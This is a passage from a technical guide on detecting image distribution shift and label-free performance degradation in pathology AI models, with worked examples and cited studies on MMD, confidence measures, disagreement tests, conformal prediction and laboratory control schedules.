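The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and researchers often base it on the median distance in the data. The measure is then

MMD² = average k within the reference set + average k within the new set − 2 · average k between the sets

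If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If both sets came from the same distribution, the result would be close to zero.

A permutation test shows whether an MMD² of 0.12 is larger than chance would produce. The software mixes the two sets, randomly divides the slides into groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again. If 9 of 999 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. All the tiles from one patient must move together, because otherwise the shuffled groups will be too similar to each other, causing too many false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise kept the four images of each breast exam together.

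Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding x lies from the reference mean μ, allowing for the usual spread and correlation of its numbers:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference set. Suppose blueness and darkness have a correlation of 0.9, because more hematoxylin increases both. A slide one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.0. A slide one standard deviation bluer but one standard deviation lighter than average has a distance of 4.5, although neither value is unusual alone. Software can score a batch by averaging the distances of its slides or by measuring the distance of the batch's mean. Averaging has the same weakness as checking images separately, because a batch of identical but ordinary slides would pass.

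An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (E) and rebuilds the image from the list (D). Its reconstruction error is

error(x) = ‖ x − D(E(x)) ‖²

An autoencoder trained on reference images usually reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a hospital can use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the reconstruction errors for reference and incoming images. It should look for lower errors as well as higher ones, because a blurred scan has less fine detail to reconstruct and may produce a smaller error than a sharp one.

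*Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues, 2022) used PixelCNN, a related network that estimates how probable each pixel is given the pixels before it. In kidney images, it detected artificial changes that people can't see. But training a single network took about 15 days on four graphics processors, which is impractical for most hospitals.

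### Train a classifier to separate old slides from new

A classifier two-sample test turns the comparison into a prediction task. If a classifier can tell new slides from reference slides better than by guessing, the two sets differ. Here is an invented example:

1. The hospital takes 200 reference slides and 200 new ones, each from a different patient. It averages the tile embeddings to get one embedding per slide.
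2. It randomly assigns 100 slides from each set to training and holds out the other 200.
3. It trains a logistic regression to predict whether a slide is from the reference set or the new batch.
4. The classifier is right about 116 of the 200 held-out slides, or 58%.
5. If the sets came from the same distribution, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1. The binomial distribution gives a probability of 0.014 of getting 116 or more right by luck.

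The p-value of 0.014 is below 0.05, so the hospital concludes that the slides have changed. To work out what changed, it can then look at the slides that the classifier most confidently identified as new, a method that Rabanser and colleagues found useful.

Counting correct answers discards some information, because it treats a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) describes a version of the test that uses the predicted probabilities and reports substantially better detection.

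### How batch size limits what a test can find

The table repeats the calculation for other batch sizes, always with as many reference slides as new ones and half of each set held out.

| New slides | Correct answers needed for p < 0.05 | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 32 of 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 113 of 200 | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 527 of 1,000 | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 of 10,000 | 50.8% |

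A test on 20 new slides can detect only an obvious change, but with 10,000, a classifier that is barely better than guessing at telling new slides from old is enough to raise an alarm. No two weeks of slides from a real laboratory are exactly alike, so a test with enough slides will nearly always find a difference.

Rabanser and colleagues came across this problem in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution, but their tests found a difference. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This difference did not matter for classification. A tiny p-value shows that a difference is real but does not measure its size, so a report should always give the size too.

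Batch size should be counted in slides, because tiles from one slide are not independent. A test that treats them as independent may detect only that the two sets of tiles come from different patients.

### Why studies rank the detectors differently

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives the usual rule for choosing a test, which is to fix the false alarm rate and pick the most powerful one. Rabanser and colleagues compared the power of several methods on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, which they altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a change.

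| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The size of the change affected detection more than the choice of method did. With 100 images, the tests on predicted probabilities detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, they missed nearly half of the small changes.

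Pathology images reversed the ranking in these results, which had favoured the model's own outputs. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) used tiles from the five hospitals in CAMELYON17, comparing a reference set drawn from all five with new batches that each came from only one. The classifier test detected the change very reliably. MMD with a similarity measure learned by a network did well from about 50 tiles upward, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the tumour model's outputs were the least reliable.

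One reason is that the hospitals' images differed mainly in appearance, which need not affect a tumour model's outputs. About half the tiles in both sets contained tumour. The classifiers also had very different amounts of training data. Rabanser and colleagues trained theirs on half of the batch, so with 100 new images it had only 50 to learn from. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on a large separate set that included tiles from the new hospital, which they don't count in the batch size. In an experiment with eye images, they cut the training data to 1%, and detection with batches of 100 fell from 100% to 72%.

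A classifier test needs many slides to learn from, so it is a good choice for a new hospital with thousands of archived slides but less suitable in the first days after a stain changes. MMD on the embeddings of an existing foundation model needs no training and can start immediately. Roschewitz and colleagues ran MMD alongside Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs, with a Bonferroni correction for the extra tests. This combination performed best overall across the changes they studied.

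### Compare the score with ordinary variation

An MMD² of 0.12 is hard to interpret unless you know how much the score varies when the images haven't changed. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, therefore divided each score by a baseline. To get the baseline, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 tiles from a reference set, the 33,560 tiles from the three familiar hospitals in CAMELYON17-WILDS, then compared each batch with the full set and averaged the results. They did the same with 20 batches from each of the two new hospitals.

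MMD was about 25 times the baseline at the new hospitals, and Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times the baseline at one and 270 times at the other. The AUC of a classifier two-sample test only doubled. These multiples don't show that Mahalanobis distance is the most sensitive measure, because AUC can't do more than double, from 0.5 to 1. The baseline for MMD is close to zero, so even a small difference can be a large multiple of it.

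The baseline was also unrealistically low, because all 20 batches came from the same 30 slides as the reference set. It includes random variation in which tiles were drawn, but not variation between days or patients. The dye-absorbing films described earlier showed that staining varies much more between days than within a single run. With a baseline like Guan and Zhou's, normal day-to-day variation could look like a serious shift.

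A hospital can build a better baseline from whole weeks of normal work. It compares each of, say, 20 weeks with the other 19 and records the scores, then compares a new week with the reference weeks in the same way. It can express the result as

scaled score = (new score − mean of reference scores) / standard deviation of reference scores

Suppose the reference scores average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A new score of 0.016 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is unremarkable, but a score of 0.030 is 5 standard deviations above. A simpler rule is to raise an alarm when the new score is higher than all 20 reference scores. If nothing had changed, this would happen about once in 21 weeks, so repeated testing will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually.

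All batches should contain about the same number of slides, because many distance measures are higher for small batches even when nothing has changed. The reference weeks should cover the normal range of staff, dye lots and seasons. If they include a period when the stain was faulty, the monitor will treat the fault as normal.

### Representation shift

The tests so far can use any network's embeddings. An alternative is to look inside the diagnostic model itself, since a change that it barely registers is less likely to affect its predictions. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, introduced an early measure of this kind, called representation shift. The last convolutional layer of a network has L filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern. The method records each filter's average response to every image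 and compares the responses in the two sets:

R = (1/L) · Σ_i W(p_ref,i, p_new,i)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the values in one set would have to move to match those in the other. If a filter's responses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the reference set and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in the new set, W is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.2.

Stacke and colleagues trained two small networks to recognize tumour tiles from one scanner and tested them on tiles from two others. The simpler network's accuracy was 88.0% on the original scanner but 51.2% and 78.4% on the new ones. With strong colour augmentation, accuracy on the new scanners was 80.2% and 82.3%, and representation shift was much smaller. Accuracy generally fell as representation shift rose, but the same shift could correspond to different accuracies. Stacke and colleagues call representation shift a coarse measure, suitable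 for a first check.

Later studies found the same loose relationship. Nisar and colleagues converted kidney images from four stains to a fifth and ran a network that outlines the kidney's filtering units.

| Original stain | Representation shift | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones H&E | 0.097 | 0.849 |
| Sirius Red | 0.119 | 0.870 |
| CD34 | 0.138 | 0.754 |
| CD68 | 0.248 | 0.683 |

The largest shift went with the worst result, but Sirius Red had a larger shift than Jones H&E and a better F1.

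Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, adapted the idea to models that score whole slides. Such a model gives each tile a weight, and most tiles have little influence on the score. The team therefore averaged the features of only the 64 tiles with the highest weights on each slide. It then compared the means μ and covariance matrices C of the two sets of slides:

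Fréchet distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For a single number with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

The team trained ten versions of a model that finds breast cancer in lymph nodes and tested them on slides from a hospital in another country. The Fréchet distance had an average correlation of 0.70 with the drop in performance, compared with 0.56 for representation shift using the same tiles. But each correlation is based on only five overlapping sets of slides, so the ranking is tentative. Neither measure shows whether performance has improved or declined, and the models did better on one type of cancer at the new hospital than on the original test slides.

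### Separate a new case mix from a new stain

A detector may raise an alarm because either the laboratory or the patients have changed. In this invented example, tumour tiles contain twice as much hematoxylin as normal ones because they have more nuclei.

| | Hematoxylin, tumour tiles | Hematoxylin, normal tiles | Share of tumour tiles | Average hematoxylin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.45 |
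| New batch with more tumour | 0.60 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.54 |
| New batch with a 20% stronger stain | 0.72 | 0.36 | 50% | 0.54 |

Average hematoxylin rises to 0.54 in both new batches. Comparing only the tumour tiles shows that the batches differ, because hematoxylin in those tiles stays at 0.60 in one batch and rises to 0.72 in the other. Guan and Zhou avoided the problem by making every batch half tumour, which they could do only because they had the diagnoses.

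Roschewitz and colleagues approximate the same comparison without labels:

1. Estimate the frequency of disease in the new batch from the model's outputs. In a simple version, suppose the model flags 90% of tumour tiles and 10% of normal ones in the reference set. If it flags 74% of the new tiles, the estimated share of tumour is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 80%. Roschewitz and colleagues use a more elaborate method based on predicted probabilities.
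2. Resample the reference set so that 80% of its tiles contain tumour.
3. Compare the embeddings again. If the difference disappears, attribute it to the frequency of disease. If it remains, the images have changed in some other way.
4. If a difference remains, compare the model's outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling but now match, both the frequency of disease and the images have probably changed.

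In tests on X-rays and eye photographs, the procedure correctly identified 85% of such combined changes with 1,000 images. Its weak point is the first step, which relies on the model detecting disease as accurately as before. If a new scanner raises every score and the model flags 74% of tiles for that reason alone, the estimate of 80% is wrong. The embeddings will probably still reveal the new scanner, but the hospital may also get a false report that tumours have become more common.

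Matching the frequency of disease doesn't account for other differences between patients. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change in patients, such as a different balance of men and women. In pathology, the mix of specimens matters too. At the new hospital in Pocevičiūtė and colleagues' study, the average AUC was 0.92 for ductal carcinoma and 0.85 for lobular carcinoma, a rarer type that is harder to diagnose. A month with more lobular cases could therefore change both the images and the results even if nothing in the laboratory had changed.

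Hospital records can help, since they usually list the organ, the type of specimen and the reason for the procedure. A hospital can compare new breast biopsies with old ones, and new lymph nodes with old ones, but small groups make changes harder to detect. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) describes a test that handles many such characteristics at once. It compares images given these characteristics, so a change in the mix of cases alone does not cause an alarm. The test can adjust only for recorded characteristics.

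The most direct comparison uses the same tissue each time. A laboratory can rescan a fixed set of slides every week and compare the new embeddings with the originals. As in the rescanning tests described earlier, a difference larger than that between repeat scans points to the scanner or to ageing of the slides. To check the stain, the laboratory can cut a fresh section from a stored tissue block and stain it alongside the day's cases. If the patients' slides look different but these control slides don't, a change in case mix becomes more likely. A recent problem with fixation could also be responsible, since the control tissue was fixed long before and wouldn't show it.

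## Judge whether the change is harmful without labels

A hospital that detects a change in its images still has to decide whether to keep using the model. Labelled slides would show whether the model has become less accurate, but pathologists may need weeks to produce them. Several methods are meant to detect a drop in accuracy sooner, using only the new images and the model's outputs.

The size of a shift does not reliably predict how much it harms a model. Guan and Zhou measured shift scores far above the baseline at the two new hospitals in CAMELYON17-WILDS, and also tested how well PathGen-CLIP performed there. This model was trained on 1.6 million pathology images paired with text, and it classifies a tile by comparing it with short descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. Its AUC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the fifth, even though the fifth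 had the larger Mahalanobis distance.

### Watch the model's confidence

Guan and Zhou therefore looked at how far the model's probabilities were from 0.5, the point at which it is undecided:

confidence index = (2/n) · Σ | p_i − 0.5 |

Here p_i is the predicted probability of tumour for tile i, and n is the number of tiles. The index is 0 if every probability is 0.5, and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 give an index of 2/3 × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.53.

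The index fell by 0.05–0.06 at the fourth hospital, where the scores for tumour and normal tiles overlapped heavily. It rose by 0.09–0.12 at the fifth, where the two sets of scores remained well separated. An entropy-based version of the index moved in the same directions. Unlike any of the distance measures, confidence therefore distinguished the harmful shift from the harmless one.

The index and the AUC moved together in all 20 batches from each hospital, but this is weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be, because each hospital's batches are resamples of the same tiles. At the fourth hospital, 20 batches of 5,000 tiles came from a pool of only 34,904, so the average tile appeared almost three times. The experiment effectively has two results, one per hospital, and an index that rose or fell at random would move in the same direction as the AUC at both hospitals a quarter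 of the time.

Every batch was also half tumour tiles, so differences in case mix could not affect the index, as they would in a clinic. Suppose the index averages 0.6 for tumour tiles and 0.9 for normal ones. If the share of tumour tiles falls from 50% to 10%, the overall index rises from 0.75 to 0.87, although the model's behaviour on each kind of tile has not changed.

The method assumes that a model's confidence falls when its performance gets worse. The invented ten-slide example from the discussion of thresholds violates this assumption. The new scanner lowered every score, so the model found two of the five tumours instead of four. But most of the scores moved away from 0.5, towards 0, so the confidence index rose from 0.52 to 0.62. A hospital that relied on the index would have concluded that the model had improved.

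### Why another study found confidence misleading

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues tested ten versions of their lymph node model on five sets of slides from a Swedish hospital and found that confidence was a bad guide to how much performance dropped. For each version, they calculated how several measures of change correlated with the drop. A useful measure would have a clearly positive correlation.

| Measure of change | Average correlation with the drop in performance | Standard deviation across the ten versions |
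|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | −0.29 | 0.46 |
| Average entropy, one model | −0.32 | 0.47 |
| Average entropy, ensemble of models | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Fréchet Domain Distance | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The two single-model measures pointed the wrong way on average, and the large standard deviations mean the direction varied between versions of the same model.

The Fréchet Domain Distance is the Fréchet distance described earlier, which compares the features of each slide's most influential tiles and doesn't use the model's confidence. If one feature's mean rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and its standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the distance is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. The opposite change also gives 0.10, so the distance can't distinguish an improvement from a decline. Using it to judge harm assumes that a larger change in the features the model relies on means worse performance. This assumption fails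 for a tumour whose features resemble those of normal tissue, because the model confidently misses it and the distance barely changes. The correlation of 0.70 is also somewhat optimistic, because Pocevičiūtė and colleagues tried between 1 and 128 tiles per slide and chose the number that worked best on the same slides, which was 64.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Performance fell much more at Guan and Zhou's fourth hospital than in the Swedish study, where average AUC on the new sets stayed within 0.05 of the original 0.87. A model that fails badly may produce many uncertain scores, while other influences on confidence can hide the effect of a small loss of accuracy.

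The two studies also defined harm differently. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the model's yes-or-no decisions match the diagnoses. On all the Swedish slides together, this coefficient fell even though AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Guan and Zhou measured only AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the shift at their fifth hospital might not look harmless to a clinic that uses a fixed threshold.

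The kind of change probably matters too. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains the poor results, and their earlier work on tiles supports this. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether low confidence could identify a network's mistakes. The AUC, here the probability that a random mistake has lower confidence than a random correct answer, was 0.83 for ductal carcinoma and 0.66 for the rarer lobular carcinoma. The network classified about 94% of tiles correctly in the ductal set and 82% in the lobular set, so its confidence was less informative where it made more mistakes. Averaging five networks raised the two AUCs by only 0.01 to 0.02.

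Confidence can still be useful at new hospitals. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish two types of lung cancer. The network classified each tile 30 times with random parts switched off, and the spread of the answers measured its uncertainty. The team set the cut-off for high confidence using only the training data. On patients from an outside collection, a model without this step was right 85.3% of the time, while the high-confidence predictions were right 97.5%.

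Dolezal and colleagues then gave the network 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither of the two lung cancers it could choose between, so every possible answer was wrong. Its confidence was appropriately low for 78.5% of the slides, but for the other 862 it predicted one of the two cancers with high confidence. A drop in confidence is therefore a good reason to investigate, but steady confidence doesn't show that a model is still accurate.

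### The same images can hide different error rates

Refining these measures cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose that slides differ only in whether their nuclei look dark or pale, and that a model calls every dark slide tumour and every pale one benign. The reference set has 600 dark slides and 400 pale ones. Half of the 1,000 slides contain tumour, and the model is right on 80% of them all. A new batch of 1,000 slides has 840 dark and 160 pale ones. The table shows three explanations for the change.

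| | Dark, tumour | Dark, benign | Pale, tumour | Pale, benign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference slides | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 80% |
| Doctors now send more slides that look dark | 630 | 210 | 20 | 140 | 77% |
| More patients have tumours | 810 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 88% |
| The laboratory's stain now darkens more benign nuclei | 450 | 390 | 50 | 110 | 56% |

The first explanation is a covariate shift, because a dark slide is as likely to contain tumour as before (75%). The second is a label shift, because slides with tumour are dark as often as before (90%), and so are benign slides (30%). In the third, neither of these relationships holds. The images and the model's outputs are the same in all three cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for all three, and that estimate will be at least 16 points off in at least one case.

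*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved the general result. Even if we know everything about the old images and their labels, and everything about the new images except their labels, we can determine accuracy on the new images only if some assumption about the shift fixes P(Y | X), the probability of each diagnosis given the image. Assuming a pure label shift is enough, and so is assuming a pure covariate shift if the new images are all of kinds seen before. But a method that is correct under one assumption will be wrong under the other, as the 77% and 88% in the table show.

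Hospital records can help choose between explanations. If the share of patients referred for suspected cancer hasn't changed, a surge in tumours is unlikely. But this evidence comes from outside the images, and a developer who offers a label-free estimate should state which explanations it rules out.

### Estimate accuracy from a confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates an accuracy rather than just raising an alarm. For a model with two classes, confidence can be the larger of the two probabilities, so a tumour score of 0.1 means 90% confidence in a benign diagnosis. The method has two steps:

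1. On labelled familiar cases, find the threshold t for which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On unlabelled new cases, take the share with confidence of at least t as the estimated accuracy.

If a model is wrong on 8% of familiar cases and 8% of its predictions on those cases have confidence below 0.70, the threshold t is 0.70. If 20% of predictions at a new hospital fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy there is 80%. For the estimate to be right, the number of low-confidence cases has to match the number of errors, but they don't have to be the same cases.

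Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times more accurate than earlier methods in tests on datasets including several from WILDS. ATC needs no retraining and almost no computation. It assumes that the threshold set on familiar cases still predicts the error rate on new ones, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts.

ATC overestimates the model's accuracy on the new scanner in the ten-slide example. On the original scanner, the model was wrong about two slides, with confidences of 0.55 and 0.60, so a threshold just above 0.60 gives the correct accuracy of 80%. On the new scanner, only one slide falls below that threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 90%. The true accuracy is 70%, because the model now misses three tumours, with confidences of 0.63, 0.71 and 0.86. Averaging the confidence values gives 81%, which is also too high.

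Recalibrating the model on familiar data doesn't solve this. For a model with two classes, temperature scaling changes every confidence value but not their order, so the same cases fall below the adjusted threshold and the ATC estimate stays the same. Scaling does change the average confidence, but Koyun found that it did harm when the model performed badly on the new data.

More training data from the original source can also make confidence less trustworthy. In Koyun's tests, when AUC on the new data was below about 0.85, adding training labels worsened calibration on that data for 86% to 88% of the combinations of model and dataset pair. Above 0.85, this happened in only 1% to 8%. Many of the failures came from pairs of datasets that differed in tissue and diagnostic categories as well as hospital, which is a more extreme shift than a change of stain. The pattern is still worrying for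 anyone who relies on average confidence, because average confidence is least reliable for the models that have failed.

### Train a second model to disagree

The earlier example of underspecification involved networks that agreed on every training tile but not on tiles from a new hospital. Disagreement tests look for such conflicts deliberately. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced one called Detectron. For a tumour detector, it works as follows:

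1. Take a small batch of unlabelled new tiles and record the deployed model's answers.
2. Train a second model of the same design to give the correct answers on the original training tiles and the opposite of the deployed model's answers on the new ones.
3. Remove the tiles on which the two models disagree and train another model on the rest. Repeat for up to five models.
4. Calculate the share of new tiles on which any of these models disagreed with the deployed one.
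5. Repeat the procedure 100 times with familiar tiles that the deployed model has not seen. If disagreement on the new tiles is above the 95th percentile of these results, raise an alarm.

The second model minimizes

loss = Σ_training ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · Σ_new ℓ(g(x), opposite of f(x))

Here f is the deployed model, g is the second model, y is the correct label and ℓ is the usual classification loss. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1 / (number of new tiles + 1). With 20 new tiles, λ is 1/21, so disagreeing on all 20 tiles carries slightly less weight than classifying one more training tile correctly. The second model should therefore disagree with the deployed model only where it can do so without misclassifying more training tiles.

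Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new models for every check. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. The developer gives the network a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each image instead of one. The monitor draws many sets of predictions from these ranges and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of familiar images. A hospital can run the monitor without the training data, but it can't simply add this layer to a finished product.

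The table shows how often each test detected the new hospital's images in CAMELYON17. Nguyen and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of familiar batches, while Ginsberg and colleagues allowed only 5%, so the comparison slightly favours D3M.

| Test | Allowed false alarms | 10 tiles | 20 tiles | 50 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs | 5% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
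| Classifier two-sample test | 5% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 5% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Detectron | 5% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| D3M | 10% | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detecting a new hospital from ten tiles is impressive, but the model's accuracy had dropped there, so these results don't show whether either test would also raise an alarm after a harmless change. The false alarm rates apply to familiar images, not to images that look different but cause no errors. A useful experiment would apply both tests to a model that stays accurate at a new hospital, such as PathGen-CLIP, whose AUC stayed high at the fifth hospital.

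Nguyen and colleagues tested a harmless shift using hospital records instead of images. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on later half-year periods. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that included older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the change. D3M needs careful tuning, because a setting that makes the sampled predictions more varied can cause it to raise an alarm every time, which catches every harmful shift but also flags harmless ones.

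Disagreement tests assume that if the deployed model is wrong about new images, another model that fits the training data equally well will classify them differently. But both models can make the same mistake, and they can also disagree when the deployed model is right. In the underspecification example, one network stayed accurate on the bluer slides and the other did not, so a disagreement test would raise an alarm whichever one the hospital had installed. The alarm would show that the training data don't determine how to classify those slides, but not whether the installed network is wrong.

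The test can also miss a harmful change, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Suppose no network of this design can distinguish a rare tumour from normal tissue. A second model can't label it tumour without also misclassifying normal training tiles, so it agrees with the deployed model, and both miss the cancer with high confidence. Ginsberg and colleagues warn practitioners not to trust the test's output blindly.

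Disagreement between models can also provide an upper limit on the error rate. In a simplified version of a method that Rosenfeld and Garg proposed in 2023, suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of familiar cases. A second model is trained to agree with it on familiar cases and disagree on new ones. The two models differ on 2% of familiar cases and 14% of new ones. Disagreement is 12 points higher on the new cases, so the deployed model's error rate there is at most 5% + 12% = 17%, plus an allowance for sampling error. This limit is valid only if the correct diagnoses don't diverge from the deployed model's answers by more than the second model does.

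Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, tested such limits on 130 combinations of models and shifts. When the method promised a very low failure rate, the true error exceeded the limit more often than promised. They also proved that the training losses behind Detectron and this method can lead to the wrong solution when there are more than two classes. Detectron's loss rewards the second model for spreading probability evenly over all the other classes, although disagreement requires only that it avoid one. With two classes, such as tumour and normal, the problem disappears. It matters for a model that assigns cancer grades, and Marchant and colleagues provide a corrected loss for that case:

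disagreement loss = −log( 1 − probability of the deployed model's answer )

They used samples of only ten patients from heart disease records with five levels of severity. The AUC for distinguishing shifted samples from familiar ones was 0.821 with Detectron's loss and 0.908 with theirs.

### Let the model give more than one answer

Conformal prediction gives, for each slide, a list of every diagnosis the software can't rule out at a chosen level of confidence, rather than a single diagnosis. It needs a calibration set of labelled slides that the developer didn't use for training.

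Suppose the calibration set has 99 cancer slides and 99 benign ones, and the model gives a new slide a cancer probability of 0.30. If 4 of the 99 cancer slides had a cancer probability that low or lower, the p-value for cancer is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. The new slide's benign probability is 0.70. If 20 of the benign slides had a benign probability that low or lower, the p-value for benign is 0.21. At 90% confidence, the software keeps diagnoses with a p-value above 0.10, so the answer is "benign". At 99% confidence, it keeps those above 0.01, so the answer is "benign or cancer" and the slide goes to a pathologist.

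If new slides come from the same distribution as the calibration slides, the answer will omit the correct diagnosis no more often than the chosen error rate, however poor the model is. A poor model will give two diagnoses more often.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies. On 794 biopsies from the familiar laboratory and scanners, the model alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction at 99.9% confidence, it made one error but flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist. The calibration set had only 366 cancers, which is too few to guarantee an error rate of 1 in 1,000, because even without any shift, a new cancer has about a 1 in 367 chance of scoring lower than all of them.

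The guarantee fails when the slides change, and Olsson and colleagues use that failure as a warning sign. They trained a model on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned on another. At every confidence level, the model's answers left out the true diagnosis more often than the guarantee allows. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needed 49 biopsies to detect the systematic difference. It needed only 10 when the biopsies came from another laboratory with a different scanner, and 12 when they came from a hospital in Stavanger where different pathologists had also graded the slides.

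Those samples are small enough to be practical, but they probably required diagnoses. Benign biopsies made up 20% of the 449 slides and 56% of the main calibration set, yet the test showed no significant difference when the model was trained and tested on the same scanner. A test that used only the model's predictions would almost certainly have detected such a different case mix. The figures of 10 to 49 are therefore better read as the number of labelled biopsies a hospital would need.

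Without labels, a hospital can track the share of slides that the software flags. In the familiar data, the software flagged 28% of benign biopsies and 14% of cancers. If only the proportion of cancers changed, the overall share would stay between 14% and 28%, so a figure well outside that range would suggest another cause. The software flagged 80% of 179 biopsies of rare tissue types that resemble something else under the microscope.

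Flagging also reduced the errors on these rare biopsies from 44 to 3. For each of the remaining three, the software confidently gave a single, wrong diagnosis. In two, it mistook Cowper's glands, which are normal tissue, for cancer, and in the third it missed a cancer that resembles harmless atrophy. The share of flagged slides can't reveal such errors, because the software never flags them.

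## Run a monitor and act on its alarms

A model can miss a cancer with high confidence on a slide that looks ordinary, and only a confirmed diagnosis will reveal the mistake. Other failures, such as a wrong colour setting on a scanner, can show up within a day. A laboratory therefore needs several checks on different schedules, a rule for flagging unusual results, and a plan for responding to them.

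### Start the checks at different points in the process

A control is a sample whose correct result the laboratory already knows. It can reveal faults only in the steps it passes through, so a laboratory needs controls that enter the process at different steps. The schedules in the table are suggestions.

| Control | Steps it tests | Faults it can reveal | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored image files | Model software | A changed version, setting or threshold | Weekly and after every update |
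| Stored slides, scanned again | Scanner and software | Dirt, poor focus, new colours or compression | Every working day |
| Fresh sections from stored tissue blocks | Cutting, staining, scanning and software | A new dye lot, an old dye bath, thicker sections | Weekly and with every new dye lot |
| Recent patients' slides with confirmed diagnoses | Everything | Poor fixation, different patients, new grading habits, confident mistakes | Every three to six months |

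Comparing the controls helps locate a fault. If the stored files get their usual scores but the rescanned slides don't, the scanner is the likely cause. If the rescanned slides also score normally but the fresh sections don't, the laboratory should check its cutting and staining.

Some control slides should have scores close to the decision threshold. A slide that scores 0.99 will still count as tumour after a shift that moves another slide from 0.55 to 0.45. Stains fade, so the laboratory should prepare a replacement set early and scan both sets for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

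Software can check every image for defects before the model scores it, including folds and bubbles on a single patient's slide, which controls can't reveal. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* tested an open-source checker on 544 slides, one day's biopsies at a busy laboratory. The checker took a median of 24 seconds per slide and found defects in a median of 1.46% of the tissue. The laboratory can also run the shift detectors described earlier on each week's images and scores.

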